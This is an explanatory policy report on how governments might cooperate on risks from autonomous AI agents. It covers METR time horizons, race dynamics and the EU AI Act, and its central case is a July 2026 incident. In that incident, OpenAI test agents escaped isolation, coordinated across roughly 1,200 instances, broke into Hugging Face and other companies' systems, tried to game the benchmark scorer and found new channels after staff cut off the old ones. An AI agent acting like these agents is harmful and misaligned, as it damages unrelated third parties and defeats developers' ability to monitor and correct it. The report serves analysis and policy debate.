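# Cooperation Between Governments on the Risks of Highly Autonomous AI Systems

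## AI systems that act with little supervision, and what they did in 2026

An autonomous AI system, or AI agent, pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Governments could cooperate on the risks of such systems by testing them jointly, warning one another of accidents, checking compliance with common rules, and responding to dangers that spread from one country to another. The subject became more urgent in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only after the victim had made it public.

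An agent is built around a language model, which can only take in and produce text. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, turns that text into action. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result. The model then reads the result and writes the next command. No step in this loop requires a person. The non-profit evaluator METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it builds its test agents this way and lets the loop run until the agent finishes or uses up its allowance of time or text.

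An AI agent's autonomy therefore depends on how closely people supervise it. Under the closest supervision, a person approves every command before the scaffold runs it. Under looser supervision, the agent works while someone watches and can interrupt. Under the loosest, a person sets the task and sees only the result. Approving each step uses up much of the time an agent saves, so people have an incentive to supervise less closely, and at scale software does the monitoring. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, far too many for staff to follow line by line.

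### How long a task agents can finish

How far people can sensibly step back depends on how much work an agent completes unaided. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta \ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a human expert and $P$ is the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which $P$ equals one half, which works out as $e^{\alpha/\beta}$. A two-hour horizon thus describes the difficulty of the work. It does not mean that the agent runs for two hours, and on tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people.

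*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In October 2026, METR's data file listed horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

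Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. The 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times in five, was about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. It rose by less than half between the two models, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$, where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so a flatter curve widens the gap. The error ranges are wide enough that the difference in growth could be noise. Still, the 80% horizon is more relevant to deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, and even one failure in five is a lot for that purpose.

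METR replaced the overstretched test in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, the earlier chart had come to show a doubling every four months, and some abilities still grow exponentially with much longer tasks added. Models' judgment lags behind, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

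Analysts disagree about how reliable METR's chart is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human timings affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on internal use at OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter, and that the 80% horizon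 at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and it compares agents with newcomers to the job rather than experienced employees. The growth rate on such tasks looks solid, but the exact number of hours and its transfer to ordinary work do not. However, breaking into a computer system resembles METR's tasks more than most office work does, since an attempt either succeeds or fails. METR also measures the horizon for agents working alone, which the agents of July 2026 were not.

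### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure. The company had detected the intrusion through monitoring that was partly AI-based and had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose system it was.

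The agents involved in the Hugging Face incident were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models on ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. Some of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

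OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, so any communication between them was already a failure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Agents assigned each other work and shared discoveries, and some risked failing their own task to gain information for the others.

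Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces the timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, but OpenAI's technical report also lists commands run on 41 Hugging Face servers, four private code repositories downloaded, and stolen credentials for cloud systems and internal messaging. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, as a base for the attack, and stored material using somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. They went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

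OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to the message board the agents were then using, and the staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal software store. They closed the routes they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed and failed to act on. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether its own data was safe. An internal alarm on 19 July started the investigation that connected the two events a day later.

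The accounts differ slightly on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the traces on its systems that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, the running notes that a model writes before it acts, and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so as to trick it. The reasoning is better evidence of motive than the traces. Many agents had already obtained the correct flag illegitimately, and they assumed in their notes that the scorer would reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

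According to those notes, agents described the attack as outside their task, in one case as "arguably unauthorized", but still joined in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. At least a fifth showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, though in the cases the investigators saw, the target was the scorer rather than a human reader.

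The investigators acknowledge several limits to the review. OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions, and could redact non-public information. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents under review would have done worse in other circumstances.

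OpenAI is not the only developer with such a case. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches by their models during tests.

### Accident, misuse and loss of control

The July case calls for distinguishing at least three kinds of AI risk, though officials often speak of them as one. An accident is unintended harm caused by an agent pursuing a task that someone legitimately gave it. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever anyone originally intended.

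Accidents, misuse and loss of control need different remedies. Better isolation and testing reduce accidents, while misuse calls for police work and limits on who gets access to a model. Protecting against loss of control depends on keeping the ability to shut a system down and recognizing in time when to do so.

Victims can find it hard to tell a deliberate attack from an accident. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face assumed there was an attacker and didn't know whether he was using a model with its safeguards broken or one that never had any. Its logs showed an intrusion, but an intrusion looks much the same whether a criminal or a misdirected test caused it, and only OpenAI had the evidence that this one was an accident.

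The incident was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the model family and locked the models away. The earlier attempt at correction is less reassuring. Staff cut off the agents' channels on 5 and 6 July, but agents had found new ones by 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls the incidents engineering failures, a view with considerable merit. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever executes code and keeping passwords short-lived and narrow in scope, both precautions that predate AI agents. On this reading, only the intruder's speed and autonomy were new. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".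 OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The company blamed it as much on alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend) as on security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on its findings. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last such warning.

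Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them used the opening against a company unrelated to their task, even though they had written the objection in their own notes. The two camps disagree about whether isolation can keep improving faster than agents' skill at defeating it, and one summer's incidents cannot settle that. The incidents do show that a competent developer can run agents for days without knowing what they are doing to other people's computers.

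### Developer, machines and victim in different places

OpenAI is an American company and Hugging Face, The Stack notes, has its headquarters in New York, so the breach was easier to handle than it might have been. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* still predicted questions about liability and disclosure, and reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Schneier writes that the same attack from a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis."

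That case is technically possible. The July attack involved a developer, a rented machine used as a base, a storage account at another firm, and a victim. The agents reached all of them over the ordinary internet, and each could have been in a different country. The clean-up also used technology from abroad. Commercial AI services blocked the processing of the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face analysed it with GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from China.

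The two companies were willing to talk to each other, and on 20 July they established the link by comparing stolen credentials. If the developer had been abroad, the victim's police would have had a complaint against an unknown attacker, while a company outside their jurisdiction held the records that could identify the attacker.

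## Why European officials say companies cannot handle these risks alone

In the months after the Hugging Face break-in, European politicians called more and more openly for governments to deal with such risks together. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle on 25 August 2026 that the EU ranks loss of control over AI among the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026). On 11 September she told reporters in Dublin that "global rules are really needed here", according to Axadle Times. Anthropic had just reported blocking users whose research might have served biological weapons, though it could not tell what they intended. Virkkunen added, according to Sada El-Balad, that EU law requires developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but that there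 is no equivalent worldwide requirement.

By 29 September she had conceded that the United States did not want international regulation. She told a conference in Brussels that the EU would seek agreements anyway. According to the Armenian site mitk.am, her reason was that agents had escaped from their environments over the summer, installed malicious code and deceived people, and that no international safety rules existed.

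Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants an international AI safety body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* (Calea Europeană). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to other leaders on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that got around test safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

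The EU's digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for legislation. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* relays what several ministers told Politico. Hungary's Zoltán Tanács said governments must act when the head of even one leading laboratory publishes such an essay, and that the EU should speak with one voice for an international agreement. France's Anne Le Hénanff said some other parts of the world think AI safety is their business and not Europe's, and she rejected that view. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta said a global understanding is needed on AI-driven propaganda and autonomous weapons. Poland's Dariusz Standerski, however, said legislation was no solution and that Europe should put more money into cybersecurity and automatic responses to attack.

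The most considered statement came on 16 November from two groups that advise the Commission, one on science and one on ethics. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough, and that highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses of AI need stronger testing and human oversight. The Commission called a joint statement by the two groups unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

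These remarks draw on four arguments: harm crosses borders, competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, developers judge their own work, and only public authorities can force companies to act. Some of these arguments support cooperation between governments, while others raise problems that a good national law would solve.

### Harm that crosses borders

Virkkunen told the Financial Times that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In one clear case, an OpenAI model broke into the Australian government's Medicare portal (Homeland Security News Wire, *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*). The EU's three financial supervisors warn that AI tools can attack infrastructure that many firms share, and that a disruption that lasts for days or hits several institutions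 at once could spread to the wider economy (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector*).

An invented example shows why this matters for who should regulate. Suppose a safety test costs €50m and would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does €10bn of harm. On average, the test prevents €100m of harm, twice its cost. But the company would have to pay for only 20% of the harm, and the state where it is headquartered would suffer only 30% of it, so the test would save each of them less than it costs.

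| Who decides | Share of the harm it counts | Value of the test to it | Decision | Chance of an accident above which it would want the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 20% | €20m | Skips the test | 2.5% |
| The home state | 30% | €30m | Does not require it | about 1.7% |
| All states together | 100% | €100m | Require it | 0.5% |

Nobody here is careless or ignorant. All three use the same probability and the same cost, and the first two decide badly for the world because other people bear most of the damage. In general, whoever counts a share $s$ of the harm wants the test when

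$$s \cdot p \cdot H > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of the accident, $H$ the harm and $c$ the cost of the test. With the figures above, $s$ has to exceed one half. The last column of the table also shows how limited the argument is. If the chance of an accident is above about 1.7%, the home state acts on its own, and if it is below 0.5%, the test is not worth the money to anyone. Cooperation changes the outcome only in between.

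The result depends on several assumptions, most obviously the one about liability. A company that had to pay for more than half the harm would buy the test unprompted. Ordinary negligence law might even create that incentive, since a court that compared the test's €50m cost with the full €100m of harm would call skipping the test careless and could make the company pay for everything. Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability even for companies that obey every AI rule, according to the summary of his essay in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The low figure of 20% therefore has to represent practical obstacles. Victims may not know whose system harmed them, as Hugging Face did not at first, they may be unable to sue abroad, or the damage may exceed what the company owns.

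The home state's share could also be much larger than 30%. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so in July the United States probably bore most of the harm and had enough reason to regulate alone. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. An accident that mainly damaged such facilities would mostly harm the country that hosts them, while the harm from a banking crisis or an epidemic would spread more evenly. The home state might also count the compensation its company pays foreigners as a national loss. If victims everywhere recover 20% of their losses and 70% of the harm falls abroad, that adds 14 percentage points and brings the home state's share to €44m, still just short of the cost. A government that ignored its companies' expenses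 would require the test anyway.

Reputation could also close the company's gap. The company in the example would have to expect an accident to lose it €3bn in business or market value, on top of the €2bn it would owe in damages. A loss that large is plausible, given that Anthropic raised $81.3bn when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But a company pays damages and loses its reputation only if someone traces the accident to it. If that happens half the time, the loss in business or market value has to exceed €8bn.

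The argument is sound where harm falls widely and victims struggle to identify or sue the developer, but weak where the damage is confined to the home state. Nobody knows the value of $p$, and a dispute over whether it is 1% or 2% would be enough to change the home state's decision.

### Competition that punishes caution

Uuk reports that officials in Brussels have also warned that fierce competition leads companies to release powerful models without sufficient safety testing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formalized this argument in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster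 for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$ and choosing safety level $s$. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$, which makes victory worth about $s-\Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The follower therefore stays behind only if

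$$s-\Delta \le s(1-e), \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

and the leader cannot afford to be any safer than that. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 0.8. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are no estimate of real odds. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can make things worse and, to their surprise, that information can too: the more the teams know about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger. That is an awkward finding for anyone who hopes that openness between developers will calm the race.

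AI companies' leads over their rivals look small. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, says in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* that even developers who worry about the technology fear slowing down because rivals could pull ahead. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" and called for slower development.

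The companies' actions in 2026 only partly fit the argument. The best evidence for it is that Anthropic rewrote its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February. Anthropic had pledged to pause development, alone if necessary, when its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. This is close to the condition in the model, where a team's safety depends on the size of its lead.

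Yet both leading companies later slowed development without any law forcing them to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, paused training of its latest models in September, and shelved a model planned for release in October. Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow, and began a trial that bars using a new frontier model to help improve its successors for 14 days, according to Mynavi News. OpenAI acted after its agents had misbehaved, but Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes the delay better evidence that a company can be cautious on its own initiative. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*,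 though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors view the delay.

The restraint was limited. Both companies kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic had launched two earlier in the month it announced the delay. Anthropic also continued its smaller research projects. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race, and it may have been, but it is also about as much time as a company can give up when its rivals are a few months behind.

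Competition evidently limits caution but does not eliminate it. The 2013 model overstates the pressure on developers because it assumes a single race for a single prize. Real developers sell to the same customers year after year and can lose them by being reckless.

How much international action this argument requires depends on whether the race is between companies or between countries. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an American law could end the race among American companies without a treaty, because it would bind all of them. The rivalry between the two countries would remain. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, said in September that Washington would not let anyone regulate American companies so heavily that they could not beat China, according to Sada El-Balad. Amodei rejects a halt to development partly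 for a similar reason. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The same reasoning about leads and enmity applies to states as to companies, though enmity between states is probably higher.

### Developers as judges of their own work

The two advisory groups want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them. Europe now relies largely on what those companies report. The most demanding duties in European law rest on what developers declare about themselves, according to an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other campaigning organisations, which Uuk summarises. Scientific advice also relies on developers. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the United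 Nations' panel of AI experts warned against developers assessing their own systems, then drew heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.

A developer left to examine itself may draw too comfortable a conclusion from what it finds, as OpenAI's staff did in June after finding the agents' message board. It may also fail to look. Daalder writes in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Anthropic did not discover that its models had attacked three real companies until it went back through its own logs after OpenAI's disclosure. Both failures can happen without bad faith, and both become more likely when a finding would delay a product.

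## What European law can do, and where its reach ends

The last of the four arguments, that only public authorities can force companies to act, is easiest to judge in the European Union, which already has a law for frontier models. The AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and form the core of most agents. The European Commission enforces that chapter through its AI Office and has been able to punish breaches since 2 August 2026.

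### Which models face the strictest rules

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this is a risk that comes from a model's most advanced abilities and could spread widely, for instance by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. Nobody can measure that directly, so the law uses the amount of calculation in training as a proxy. It presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, though the European Commission is reviewing the threshold. Engineers estimate the figure with a rule of thumb,

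$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens comes out just above the threshold.

Training compute is a crude measure of danger. It doesn't account for what a scaffold adds, and better training methods can give a smaller model the same abilities. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. A developer may also argue that its model poses no such risk despite meeting the criteria, as Taylor Wessing explains. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so notice may be due long before release.

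### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act imposes four duties on these developers. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's development as well as its sale or use (RGPD, *Article 55*). They must report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack (Nemko Digital).

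The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it meets the duties another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but remains bound by the Act.

Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always examine, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. A signatory must decide in advance how much of this risk is acceptable and which abilities would signal that a model is approaching that limit. It then tests the model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and reports the results to the AI Office before release. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not go ahead.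 Its security measures must also account for the model trying to copy its own parameters to another computer. The Code suggests safeguards such as keeping a model's written reasoning transparent and defending against a model that undermines its other safeguards.

Much of this is relevant to the events of July, when readable reasoning was the best evidence of what the agents were trying to do. But the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, so the Code only partly addresses the complaint that developers judge their own work.

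### What the Commission can do and has done

Until August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. In May, OpenAI had offered it access to a cybersecurity model but Anthropic had not, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to run its own evaluation, and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. It is also building its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

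The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20bn risks at most €600m. Press reports often overstate the fines. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, for example, gives a maximum of €35m or 7% of global turnover, which would be €1.4bn for the same developer. That limit applies to prohibited practices, such as the AI "nudification" apps in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order. It must hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

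Even the lower ceiling could change a company's decision. In the earlier example, a company skipped a €50m safety test because the test was worth only €20m to it. A possible fine of €600m would cover the €30m gap once the chance of paying it exceeded 5%. Unlike a claim for damages, the fine does not depend on an accident happening. The Commission's ability to notice that the test was missing matters more than the ceiling.

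What European law can do depends partly on the AI Office's staffing. Before its new powers began, the office had 140 people, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

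Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and what data they trained on. The questions about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring went to a separate group. The Commission has not named its members, and the figure of 30 is little guide to how many companies the safety inquiry covers.

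OpenAI and Anthropic were in that group, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* adds Google to the group. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was then still gathering information and had not announced any breach.

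### Models in testing and in the developer's own offices

The Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin on 14 October that this includes developers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). But the Act does not cover research and development before release, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The Hugging Face break-in happened during such work.

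Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-in. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

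Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better. Article 55 mentions risks from development, but the duty applies to models on the market, and most of the July activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to Freshfields, the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That limit gives the Commission little help, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an escape. The Commission has a stronger case when it asks how OpenAI secures the models it already sells in Europe. Poor isolation in a research test is relevant to that question even if the Act does not cover the test.

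Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes to help build their successors. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk. On this reading, the Act covers a frontier model that a developer uses in its Paris office. It probably does not cover the same model used only in California, because the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union. The rule on internal use also comes from a recital, an explanatory passage that guides judges but cannot create a duty by itself.

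### Armies, and evidence held abroad

The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever develops them and however capable they are (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). If a developer sells the same model to the public and to an army, the Act still governs the civilian product.

Even where the Act applies, investigators may be unable to obtain the evidence. After the July break-in, OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning. The Commission can demand such records and fine a company that withholds them, but its powers over general-purpose models do not include searching a data centre in another country. Fines are also a poor way to obtain records that investigators do not know exist. Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, conceded in Dublin that "we cannot enforce law beyond the jurisdiction of the European Union" (LBC's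 *EU ‘satisfied for now’ on AI regulation, says justice commissioner*).

### The missing liability rules

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output, so victims would not have had to prove that link, the hardest part of their case.

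Victims can still sue under national negligence law or the EU's revised rules on defective products, which treat software as a product and do not require proof of fault. These rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate private individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but do not compensate businesses. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to prove negligence, possibly against a foreign developer that holds most of the evidence.

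Uuk, of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see a legislative gap here. The gap also weakens prevention, because a company that expects to pay for little of the harm has less reason to buy a safety test.

### How the European market extends the rules

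EU law can influence conduct abroad without applying there. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and if a separate European version would cost too much, it applies those standards everywhere.

Frontier models fit this pattern in one important respect. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it around the world. If it tests the model for dangerous abilities to sell it in Europe, customers elsewhere benefit from the same test. Virkkunen said in August that global technology companies take EU rules into account, according to Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkması ciddi güvenlik riski oluşturuyor*. She is not a neutral source, but most leading American developers signed at least the safety part of the Code.

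The effect is weaker for anything a developer can easily vary by region, such as the release date or the monitoring of users. In 2024 Meta, citing regulatory uncertainty, released some of its Llama models as free downloads under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. Losing access to the EU market would not deter a developer that never wanted European customers. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a freely downloadable model, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already saved, including copies outside Europe.

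The threat to exclude a model also has to be believable. In the spring the Commission was seeking access to the latest cybersecurity models so that Europe could defend itself. Banning such a model would deprive European defenders of it while attackers elsewhere might still have it. American opposition to foreign regulation also makes a ban politically harder.

### Whether the EU is "well equipped"

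The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission. The same day, Virkkunen called the EU "well equipped" to deal with rogue agents, though she had said four weeks earlier that global rules were needed. Five days later in Dublin, McGrath similarly said that he was "satisfied for now" with Europe's rules but that the EU could not deal with AI on its own.

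The two claims are compatible if "well equipped" refers to models on sale in Europe. The Commission has substantial powers over those models, though few people to use them. But Virkkunen was speaking about rogue agents, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a test of a model that was not on sale anywhere. If the Commission reads the Act correctly, it can intervene once such an agent has affected the European market, but if Scannell is right, it may have to wait until the developer releases the model. Under either reading, the law offers little protection before an agent escapes, so Virkkunen's September statement is more convincing.

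The EU could address some gaps without a global agreement. It could adopt liability rules and narrow the research exemption, at least for tests within its territory or with effects there. But European inspectors would need the consent of the US or Chinese government to inspect a laboratory in California or Shanghai.

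## What governments have promised each other so far

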